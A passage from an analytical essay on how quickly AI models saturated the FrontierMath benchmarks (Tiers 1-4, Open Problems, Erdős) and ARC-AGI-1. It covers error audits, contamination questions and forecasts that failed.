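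The released o3's low score is weak evidence of cheating. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the public version would probably have retained some of them too. A more natural explanation is that the released version used less computing power, which the ARC Prize Foundation's account supports. The June 2026 results are stronger evidence that a high score doesn't require OpenAI's access to the problems, though they don't show how much that access helped o3. The leading model, at 87%, came from Anthropic, a competitor with which Epoch can't share the problems unless OpenAI agrees.

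### Errors in 42% of the problems

By the first half of 2026, models were solving about half of the original test. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, gives 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and 50% for the previous best, but had no confirmation of how the tests were run. Further progress seemed likely to be slow. An October 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* was titled "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". Epoch's audit has since shown that many of the remaining problems were out of reach because they were faulty.

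An error found a year earlier had been a warning about the quality of the problems. The essay's author spotted within five minutes that the first of the published samples, about a conjecture of Emil Artin's on prime numbers, made no sense as written because a formula was wrong. The problem had been on Epoch's website for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the error. The problem's author corrected the formula but objected to calling the whole problem nonsense, arguing that models had reportedly found approximately correct answers and so must have roughly understood the intended question.

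Epoch's estimate of the error rate kept rising. At launch it was 5% of problems, based on second reviews of a random sample. A month later, Besiroglu told Pillay that around 10% of the solutions were wrong and that Epoch was trying to get this down to 5%. The 2026 audit raised the figure to 42%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected edition, which came out on 12 June. Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed another 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 now have 295 problems, of which 10 are public and 285 count towards the score.

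The launch estimate was probably so far off because these problems are as hard to check as they are to solve. A reviewer may have to spend days deriving an answer to be sure of it, and one who only reads through the author's solution can easily miss a small slip. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". By 2026 models could attempt every problem from scratch, and reviewers could look for errors where the models' answers disagreed with the answer key. This method finds errors most easily in problems that models can solve, so some of the problems that every model still gets wrong may also be faulty.

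Scores on the corrected edition are higher for every model, but the ranking is similar. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a share *e* of the problems is faulty, and that no model gets credit for any of them. A model that solves a share *s* of the sound problems then scores

*s*(1 − *e*)

on the whole test. The errors multiply every model's score by the same factor, so they lower all the scores without changing the order. They also shrink the gaps between models, which made the original test worse at telling them apart.

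The same formula gives a rough estimate of the share of sound problems that models had been solving. If models could earn no credit on the third of the problems that Epoch had flagged in May, but could on all the others, GPT-5.5 Pro's 52% corresponds to 78% of the sound ones. If they could earn no credit on any of the faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3, it corresponds to 91%. The true share may be lower, because a model can still match the answer key by guessing what a badly worded problem was meant to ask. Even so, the rise from 52% to 87% within a few months came largely from the corrections. The highest possible score on the original test was about 67% under the first assumption and 57% under the second, so under either one the faulty problems alone would have kept scores within the October newsletter's "less than 70%".

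The errors may also mean that o3's score of 25.2% in December 2024, which shocked Epoch, was too low. If the 180 problems that OpenAI used had a similar share of errors, o3 solved between 38% and 44% of the sound ones.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the day the corrected edition came out, just over nineteen months after the launch. If the hardest tier still makes up about a quarter of the problems, Fable 5 must have solved nearly half of that tier even if every problem it missed came from there. It did so without help from a specialist or graduate student. Tao's remark was right about the models of 2024 but not those of mid-2026. Whether it failed as a forecast depends on whether nineteen months counts as the "near term".

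With 285 problems, a gap of about 5 points is meaningful near 90%, so a model that scored 92% or 93% would still have been measurably better than Fable 5. But the test was already saturated under the looser definition, a score of 80%. Companies also seem to have moved on from it. OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra, announced in September 2026, listed a score of 98% on Tier 4 and left out Tiers 1 to 3.

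## FrontierMath Tier 4 and the move to unsolved problems

In the spring of 2025, once OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about a fifth of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, Elliot Glazer started on a fourth tier. The set, dated 1 July 2025, has 50 problems from research mathematics, and a specialist may need weeks to solve one. Epoch published two and kept the other 48 private. Models saturated Tier 4 within a year. Epoch's next two FrontierMath benchmarks, both from 2026, consist of problems that nobody had solved.

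### How mathematicians wrote Tier 4

Scientific American reports that contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement and discussed their work only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems from it. A contributor earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve. This reward was a form of adversarial filtering, so the low first scores partly reflect o4-mini's particular weaknesses.

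Good problems came in slowly, and in May 2025 Epoch invited 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to finish the set. In groups of six, they tried to write problems that they could solve and o4-mini couldn't. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia who consults for Epoch, gave the model what he considered an open question in number theory, at the level of a good PhD problem. It spent two minutes on the relevant literature, tried a simpler version of the problem first, and had a correct answer after about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the mathematicians had found ten problems that the model couldn't solve.

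Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań wrote one of the 50 Tier 4 problems. He told Research in Poland (2025) that his written solution fills 13 dense pages and that the answer is a very large number, so that nobody could guess it by luck. He thought a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month just to find an approach, and that nobody could solve the whole set.

### How long they expected it to last

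Epoch AI wanted problems for the Berkeley meeting that were "resistant to current AI problem-solving strategies", a criterion that did not cover later models. Before they left, the mathematicians there were discussing a "tier five" of questions that even the best of them couldn't answer.

In September 2025, when models had solved only four of the problems, Naskręcki expected AI to saturate the test "in just two to three years", by which he meant answering most of the problems correctly. That put saturation between September 2027 and September 2028.

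In early 2026 Burnham forecast that FrontierMath would probably saturate within two years. At the time, the best models could solve about a third of Tier 4.

| Date | Model | Private problems | Score as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 48 | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 48 | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 48 | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 48 | 38% |
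| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 41 (corrected edition) | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 41 (corrected edition) | 98% |

Test conditions changed over time. Epoch AI says it raised its harness's token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It later ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with the harness.

The corrected edition of June 2026 makes a much bigger difference. If models could earn no credit on any of the 19 problems that Epoch corrected or removed, the highest possible score on the original test was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved around 60% of the other problems by March. In May, Tech Jack Solutions reported a score of 48% for Google DeepMind's AI Co-mathematician. On the same assumption, that system had solved 77% of the other problems. A good deal of the jump to 88% in June therefore came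 from the corrections.

Models had solved most of the problems nine months after Naskręcki spoke, at least fifteen months earlier than he expected. Burnham's forecast of "within two years" set only a latest date, so it was correct, but models needed only a few months. Both men knew the field and the recent scores, but neither could have known how many of the remaining problems were faulty, because a problem with an undetected error looks the same as one that is too hard for AI.

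On the corrected edition, Fable 5 missed five problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed one. That gap of about 10 points could be due to chance, which becomes an unlikely explanation at these scores only when the gap reaches about 11. Comparing the models problem by problem doesn't establish that Astra is better either. In the case most favorable to Astra, Fable 5 also missed the one problem Astra missed, leaving four that only Astra solved. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

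By that standard, Tier 4 was saturated in June 2026, between eleven and twelve months after its release. Tiers 1 to 3 were saturated in the same month, nineteen months after their release. Tier 4 lasted less time only because it was released later, and making its problems much harder for people did not delay saturation. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 12 points lower on Tier 4 than on Tiers 1 to 3, but Fable 5 scored about the same on both.

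### Did OpenAI's access to the problems help?

OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the original 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20. OpenAI's models did worse on the 28 than on the withheld 20, though they should have done better on the 28 if access had helped them.

| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI could see | Solved of the 20 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
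| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison, in which GPT-5 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before. The second comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the third from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

These three rows are not independent tests, because later models mostly solved the same problems again. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved between them, plus four new ones. Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was not statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that the withheld problems happen to be easier, which could mask a small benefit from access. Testing a model from another company, which has seen none of the solutions, would show whether the withheld problems are easier.

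In Tiers 1 to 3 the gap is reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, a difference that could also be due to chance.

By September the question of access to solutions mattered less, because access can't explain Astra's result. Epoch had removed only seven problems from Tier 4, so if it kept the same division, at least 13 withheld problems remained. Astra missed only one problem in the entire set, so it solved at least 12 of the withheld ones.

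### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026 with 14 problems. Epoch thought AI would likely "soon" solve problems no human had solved, but gave no date for any of them. The first trials were discouraging. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve warm-up versions with known answers. On the real problems, they tended to try numerical optimisation when a new idea was probably needed, or they identified the problem as open and stopped.

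The person who contributes a problem judges how much a solution would matter, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four levels:

- **Moderately interesting:** at least ten years old, with serious attempts by at least two independent teams.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved something like it.
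- **Major advance:** mathematicians across a broad field such as number theory would take notice.
- **Breakthrough:** most mathematicians would want to know about it, whatever their own field.

Since nobody knows the answers, Epoch chooses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and writes a checking program for each. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows very quickly, but there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, far too many to try them all.

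Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can check every case, so the model submits an algorithm, and Epoch runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works for every number.

A checking program can confirm that a matrix or polynomial has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that a program could accept. It left out problems where mathematicians agree that no such solution exists, and kept those without a consensus. One of the problems it kept amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that a certain kind of four-dimensional space must be an ordinary sphere. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture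 in December 2026.

### What AI has solved so far

The first solution came in March 2026, within a few months of the announcement. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who got it from GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also solved it, at least some of the time, once Epoch gave them a suitable harness.

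Epoch removed that problem in July, although it says it tries to rate problems conservatively so that it won't have to downgrade one after a model has solved it. It had decided that the problem was not notable enough. The conjecture was also seven years old, which is too recent for the lowest level as Epoch now defines it.

Epoch AI's record of changes shows how much work such a benchmark needs. By the end of July, the set had grown to 50 problems, and Epoch had withdrawn two of the four examples in its original announcement because their checking programs might not recognise a correct solution. The two included the only breakthrough among the original four. In September, Epoch withdrew another problem because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check exists.

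Two harder problems were solved in August. The first, in the "major advance" category, was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have exactly the symmetries of M23, a group of 10,200,960 ways to rearrange 23 objects. M23 was the last of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic for which nobody had found such a polynomial. The team that found one had worked closely with AI, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. Epoch credited the humans. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with solving the second problem, a Hadamard matrix found by three people and Anthropic's Claude.

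Several more joint solutions made this rule look too strict. On 16 September Epoch added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that require a yes-or-no answer on whether AI solved a problem.

### When would Open Problems be saturated?

Epoch retires each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. Models don't get percentage scores, so the usual signs of saturation, such as top models bunching near a ceiling, can't appear. Some of the problems probably have no solution, so the set may never run out. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, one of the three editors, concludes in Epoch's commentary that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

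Litt expected a burst of solutions to the easier problems over the following months and years, and then a lull. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, another editor, expected solutions to come in batches as new models came out, with long quiet periods in between. Both made these forecasts for the full launch in July 2026, and two solutions in August are consistent with both.

Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, the third editor, made a prediction with a date. Within a year, he wrote, AI would prove at least one "genuinely dramatic" result, but for at least that long its breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The dramatic result took four months. As Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recounts, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models. This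 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. (Naskręcki had said in 2025 that "no current model" would prove it, which remains true of the models of 2025.)

The other half of Romik's prediction is holding up less well. The Riemann hypothesis is a general statement, and Alpöge proved it rather than finding a counterexample. Counterexamples were also a minority in OpenAI's 6 October release of results on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78, or 21%.

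Romik had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate what Open Problems leaves out. A program could check a counterexample, which would disprove the hypothesis, but no simple program can check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. Open Problems therefore can't record proofs like the most celebrated AI proof of 2026. Bloom similarly says that a full set of solutions would put AI at or beyond the frontier of research in many areas, but only "for a certain type of question".

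### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch's next benchmark, announced on 1 September 2026, removes much of that limit. Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In August 2026, 652 of them were unsolved. AI companies had been advertising their solutions to Erdős problems for months. Bloom had objected to using the list as a benchmark because many of its problems were obscure and turned out to be easy.

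For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and important. Each had to be one whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this standard.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argue that this suits open problems better than separate checking programs do, because Lean can handle general statements, a proof that passes settles the conjecture instead of just providing evidence, and a false conjecture is still a fair task since the model can disprove it. They also wanted to count failures, because companies usually announce only the problems their models solve, not all the ones they try, so outsiders can't work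 out a success rate.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and a limit of 72 hours. It can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but not the internet. At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). The four other models that Epoch tested, including Claude Fable 5, solved none. In the same week, The Next Web (2026) reported Astra's near-perfect score on Tier 4.

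Astra's official run in fact settled a third conjecture, the oldest on the list. Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem, and it dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but a set of the same size can have a smaller largest member, as 3, 5, 6 and 7 do. Erdős asked how far this saving can go. He conjectured that there is a fixed fraction *c*, greater than zero, such that the largest member *N* of any such set of *n* numbers satisfies

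*N* ≥ *c* · 2ⁿ.

The best earlier construction brought *N* down to about 0.22 · 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that *N* can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough. The attempt cost $405. Epoch had metered it at an older model's prices, which were about half of Astra's, and at the real prices the solution was over budget and didn't count. The benchmark's lowest scores therefore depend on price as well as ability, and prices tend to fall.

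Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that across all attempts Astra solved five of the 68, for more than $220,000 in total. It disproved one conjecture, about colouring infinite networks, in all six attempts, for as little as $47. It solved two others in only one attempt out of three. It failed to solve another 56 conjectures in two to five complete attempts each.

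Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on problems of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon", and didn't predict when the benchmark would be saturated. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, eight weeks later, whether by Epoch's attempts or anyone else's. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result in that release very roughly between $100 and $1,000, so OpenAI's advantage didn't come from enormous spending on each successful proof.

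These outside solutions don't raise any model's official score, but they leave fewer problems for testing later models, which may have learned the published proofs in training. Epoch plans to drop conjectures whose solutions were published before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If people and companies keep publishing solutions at the pace of September and October, the set will be too small to distinguish good models long before one of them scores 90% on it within the budget.

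A low score also understates what a model can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances in May 2026, the argument took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model that had the same idea but only $300 to spend would probably have scored zero.

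## ARC-AGI-1: a claim that scaling alone would not succeed

In November 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published 1,000 puzzles that most people find fairly easy but that he thought no existing AI technique could handle. FrontierMath's designers, by contrast, wanted problems that even specialists would find hard. Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and later added "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to the name. The original edition is now known as ARC-AGI-1, and two harder ones have followed. His main prediction was that language models would not solve the puzzles just by getting bigger, not that the puzzles would last a particular length of time.

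### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle consists of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver works out the rule from a few pairs of input and output grids, typically three, and then has to draw the output for a new input, choosing the output's size as well as the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and later competitions allowed two.

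*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) includes an example puzzle in which a red shape slides towards a blue one until they touch. Suppose the first example has a red block in columns 1 and 2 and a blue block in columns 8 and 9 of the same rows. In the output, the red block is in columns 6 and 7 and the blue one has not moved. So far, the rule could be "move red five columns to the right". In the second example, the red block starts above the blue one, with three empty rows between them, and moves down three rows, which rules out that simpler rule. A solver who has understood the puzzle can handle a test grid in which the red block starts to the right of the blue one and has to move left.

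Solving this takes some idea of what an object is and what it means for two objects to touch, but no language or facts about the world. Chollet limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which covers objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Children have this knowledge by about the age of four. He also avoided generating puzzles with a program, because a developer who figured out how the program worked could solve them all at once.

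Of the 1,000 puzzles, 800 are public, 100 are private, and 100 are semi-private. The semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but AI companies may see them in part because their models take the test through an online interface.

### Why Chollet wanted easy puzzles

Chollet argues in his paper that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, so they must be good at learning and can probably learn other things too, but a chess program may be unable to do anything else.

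He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. The full definition also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from anything the system has practised. Including computing cost is optional, which matters for a later result.

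A test of this needs tasks that are new to both the solver and its developers, with only a few examples of each. A few are enough for a person because the tasks are built from core knowledge, which people already have, and only the combination is new. Chollet thought that a model trained on enormous numbers of examples would fail without similar ones to draw on. The puzzles would therefore be hard for AI only if he was right about how models work.

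### What he expected

In 2019, Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear "approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning, which trains large neural networks and is the basis of all language models. He suggested software that searches for a short program to turn each example input into its output. He expected that software able to solve the puzzles as well as people would be useful for a wide range of human tasks, but called this "highly speculative" and warned that the test might have unforeseen shortcuts.

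Chollet gave his fullest account of the claim about language models on 11 June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, also included Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, who was launching the ARC Prize with Chollet that day. Chollet described a language model as a vast memory of patterns and small programs. When it is given a familiar kind of problem, he said, it retrieves a suitable program and applies it. A bigger model with more training data has more programs to retrieve, which makes it more useful but no better at putting together a new one. He had been saying for years that bigger models would continue to bring gains, but also that "if you keep scaling up deep learning, this will not lead to AGI".

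Chollet's claim was only that larger language models trained in the same way would not solve ARC. It did not cover systems that adapt to a puzzle while working on it. In the same interview, he praised a system by the researcher Jack Cole that retrained a small language model on each puzzle's examples before answering. He also considered it legitimate to let a language model write and run code.

Chollet and Knoop also made looser predictions in the interview. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but added, "I'm not saying it's not going to happen." He would not have been impressed by a model that got there by training on millions of similar puzzles. Knoop said, "My prior is that ARC is going to take years to solve." The main prize, $500,000 at launch and $600,000 according to a later report, would go to the first team to reach 85%, which Knoop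 called the lower bound of the human average. He didn't expect anyone to win it that year.

Patel objected that his friends who were most optimistic about language models also thought something was missing. They expected developers to add it fairly easily within a couple of years, through the kind of training that later produced reasoning models. Chollet replied that time would tell, but that his intuition was the reverse. He thought that making the memory bigger was easy and that the reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, three months later.

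### The evidence in June 2024

A good deal of evidence supported Chollet's claim. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles. By early 2024 the record had risen only to about a third. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models had grown more than 10,000-fold in the meantime.

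That comparison is only a rough test of scaling, because Cole's team set the later record with a small model. Scores for large models answering directly are more informative. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%. On the semi-private puzzles, where contamination is less likely, they scored 5% and 14%. Newer models were doing better, but at that rate they would take a long time to reach 85%.

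Progress was also slow because few people were working on ARC. Knoop told Patel that very few of the people he asked had heard of it. The first competition offered only $20,000 in prizes, and the next two offered $100,000 each.

The test was also easier in one respect than its top scores suggested. ARC Prize's team later found that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one entry got it right. Nearly all of those solutions came from brute-force search, which Chollet didn't regard as intelligent. A single system combining the entries would still have had to choose between their conflicting answers, but brute-force search could produce correct answers to about half of a test that was supposed to resist it.

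### From 34% to 88% in six months

| Date | System | What it did during the test | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First competition winner | searched combinations of operations | 20% | private |
| End of 2023 | Cole's team, MindsAI | retrained on each puzzle's examples | 33% | private |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | answered directly | 5% | semi-private |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method | wrote and tested thousands of programs | 43% | semi-private |
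| 2024 | o1-preview | reasoned before answering | 18% | semi-private |
| November 2024 | the ARChitects | retrained on each puzzle's examples | 53.5% | private |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, less computing | reasoned before answering | 76% | semi-private |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | reasoned before answering | 88% | semi-private |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | reasoned before answering | 53% | semi-private |

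The first large improvement took six days of work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had started on the puzzles a few days before Patel recorded the interview. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes giving the model each puzzle as images and text, along with worked examples of how to reason about other puzzles. GPT-4o then wrote around 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the hidden rule. Greenblatt's software ran them all on the example inputs and sent the 12 most promising failures back to the model with their outputs. The model then made about 3,000 attempts to fix them. A majority vote among the programs that got every example right decided which answers to submit.

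This approach solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles. A version with about 2,000 programs per puzzle scored 43% on the semi-private set, where the same model had scored 5% on its own. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. Greenblatt predicted that ARC would be one benchmark among many that "just gets solved by scale".

Greenblatt also concluded that GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples in front of it, which Chollet had said language models hardly do. A few thousand random Python programs would solve nothing, so the model's guesses must already have been close to the right rule. Chollet's answer, which a commenter quoted under the post, was that writing many programs and keeping the ones that work is program synthesis, the method he had been recommending. He had indeed approved of this kind of system before he saw the result. But Greenblatt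 also had a point, because a search of this size only works if the model proposing the programs is good, and much larger training runs had produced that model.

The 2024 competition ran from June to November and attracted 1,430 teams. Entries had to run without internet access on a single, fairly old graphics processor for at most 12 hours, which came to about $10 of computing for 100 puzzles. The most successful technique was Cole's test-time training. Before attempting a puzzle's test grid, the system makes many variants of the puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating them or swapping colours, and adjusts the model's weights until it gets them right. MindsAI reached 55.5% but kept its code secret, so first prize went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. These systems also relied heavily on extra ARC-like puzzles for training, including one collection of 400,000. This is close to the practice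 that Chollet had told Patel would defeat the purpose of the test.

In early December, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the unclaimed grand prize was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". They expected every leading AI system to adopt program search or something like it within 12 to 24 months. They also estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost several million dollars for the whole set.

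About two weeks later, OpenAI announced o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, had checked a preview version's results on the semi-private set, where the model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. The higher score cost around $2 million in total, not far from what the foundation had just estimated for Greenblatt's method. People solve these puzzles in about 30 seconds on average.

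Nobody won the grand prize, because o3 was not open source and cost far more than the $10 limit. Its score of 88% was above the 85% threshold, but the standard error on 100 puzzles is about 3 points, so the difference could be luck. The threshold was also a fairly low estimate of human ability. According to Greenblatt, the 85% average came from paid online workers on the public training puzzles, which are easier. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

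### What o3 had practised

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the preview was trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, presumably from the public part. This was legitimate, because Chollet's original rules assume that a solver has studied the public training puzzles, which demonstrate the format and the core knowledge involved. A few hundred puzzles is also far fewer than the millions he had warned about, though OpenAI could have generated more. But the preview had still been trained on this kind of puzzle before it was tested.

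OpenAI said that the version of o3 it released in April 2025 had not been trained directly on ARC. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, more than 20 points below the preview. This version, which had also fallen short on FrontierMath, used less computing than the preview, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the lack of direct training. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

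### Did o3 refute the claim?

It is easy to argue that the result proved Chollet wrong. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% in a year, and Knoop expected ARC to take years. Six months later a language model scored 88%. OpenAI had used roughly the method that Patel's optimistic friends had described, and those friends had never claimed that ordinary training would be enough. Their view was far more useful for predicting AI progress than Chollet's. He had told Patel that he saw language models as "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI", and a reader who believed this in June would have been badly unprepared for the result in December.

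The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, gives his side of the argument. It says that ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard as ordinary training grew, and that the breakthrough came from a new method, reasoning during the test. It adds that the newest language models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. On this reading, o3's result bore out the claim that scaling alone would not succeed.

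The reply is fair, given what Chollet said in June 2024. He had named adaptation during the test as the missing ingredient before o1 or o3 existed, and he didn't dismiss o3 as memorisation after its results came out. The foundation accepts that reasoning models have some real ability to deal with novelty. The claim about scaling held up, but his intuition that the missing ingredient would be very hard to add held up poorly, as did the expectations about timing.

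He had also told Patel that going much beyond local generalisation required "a different type of model", with a program search as its outer structure. This claim is harder to assess, partly because OpenAI has not published how o3 works and ARC Prize could only speculate. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model's written reasoning can be seen as a program in ordinary language. If so, almost any model that reasons is doing program search, and his prediction could hardly have failed.

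In 2024, a commenter defending Chollet under Greenblatt's post had proposed a stricter test. The commenter wrote that the claim that language models need an added program search would be false if someone got a high score by only prompting a model with the puzzles and taking its answers. Reasoning models now appear to take the benchmark this way, although a search could be running inside the company's system.

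### What would settle the question

The most direct test of Chollet's claim would be to give fresh ARC-AGI-1-style puzzles to a series of increasingly large models that have no reasoning training and must answer at once. If their scores rose towards 85%, the claim would be wrong. *ARC-AGI-3* says such models still do poorly but gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether they have stopped improving or are still improving slowly.

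The puzzles would have to be new because current models have probably seen many of the old ones. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This kind of contamination should help a model, so if models without reasoning training still fail on the old puzzles, their failure is even stronger evidence for Chollet's claim.

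Another experiment would keep the reasoning method the same and vary the model's size. If small models gained as much as large ones, most of the improvement would be due to the method. If only large models gained much, scale would have been essential, as the optimists believed. Some evidence suggests that size matters less than one might expect, though it comes from networks that scored far below 88%. Chollet and colleagues describe one with 7 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another, with only 76,000, starts untrained on each puzzle, learns only from that puzzle's grids, and solves 20%.

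The new method was not enough by itself either. The o1 preview, a reasoning model, scored 18%, barely more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the o3 preview reached 88% a few months later with much more computing. ARC Prize had already noted in its post on o1 that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by a similar amount each time the computing used during the test was multiplied by a given factor, much as Greenblatt had found when he sampled more programs. It seems that someone had to find a new method, and that much of the remaining gain then came from using more computing. Much of the disagreement is over whether to call that second step scaling.

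Neither experiment would show whether the preview could have scored as well without training on ARC puzzles. OpenAI could have tested this by training a second copy without the puzzles and running it with the same amount of compute. Chollet told Patel that he would most like to see a score of 80% from a model that had not been trained with the test in mind.

Researchers can also test whether a model that gives the right answer has learned the rule. *PotARCin* (2026), which describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, tests whether models can apply a puzzle's rule to closely related cases. In the sliding puzzle, for example, a model that had learned the rule should still succeed if the grid were larger or the red block had further to go. A model that had matched the puzzle to something similar in its training might solve only the original.

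## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: successors that fell faster

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 preview scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five years, but AI systems mastered ARC-AGI-2 in about a year. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. Just over five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with one harness and 62.7% with another.

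### Harder puzzles in the same format

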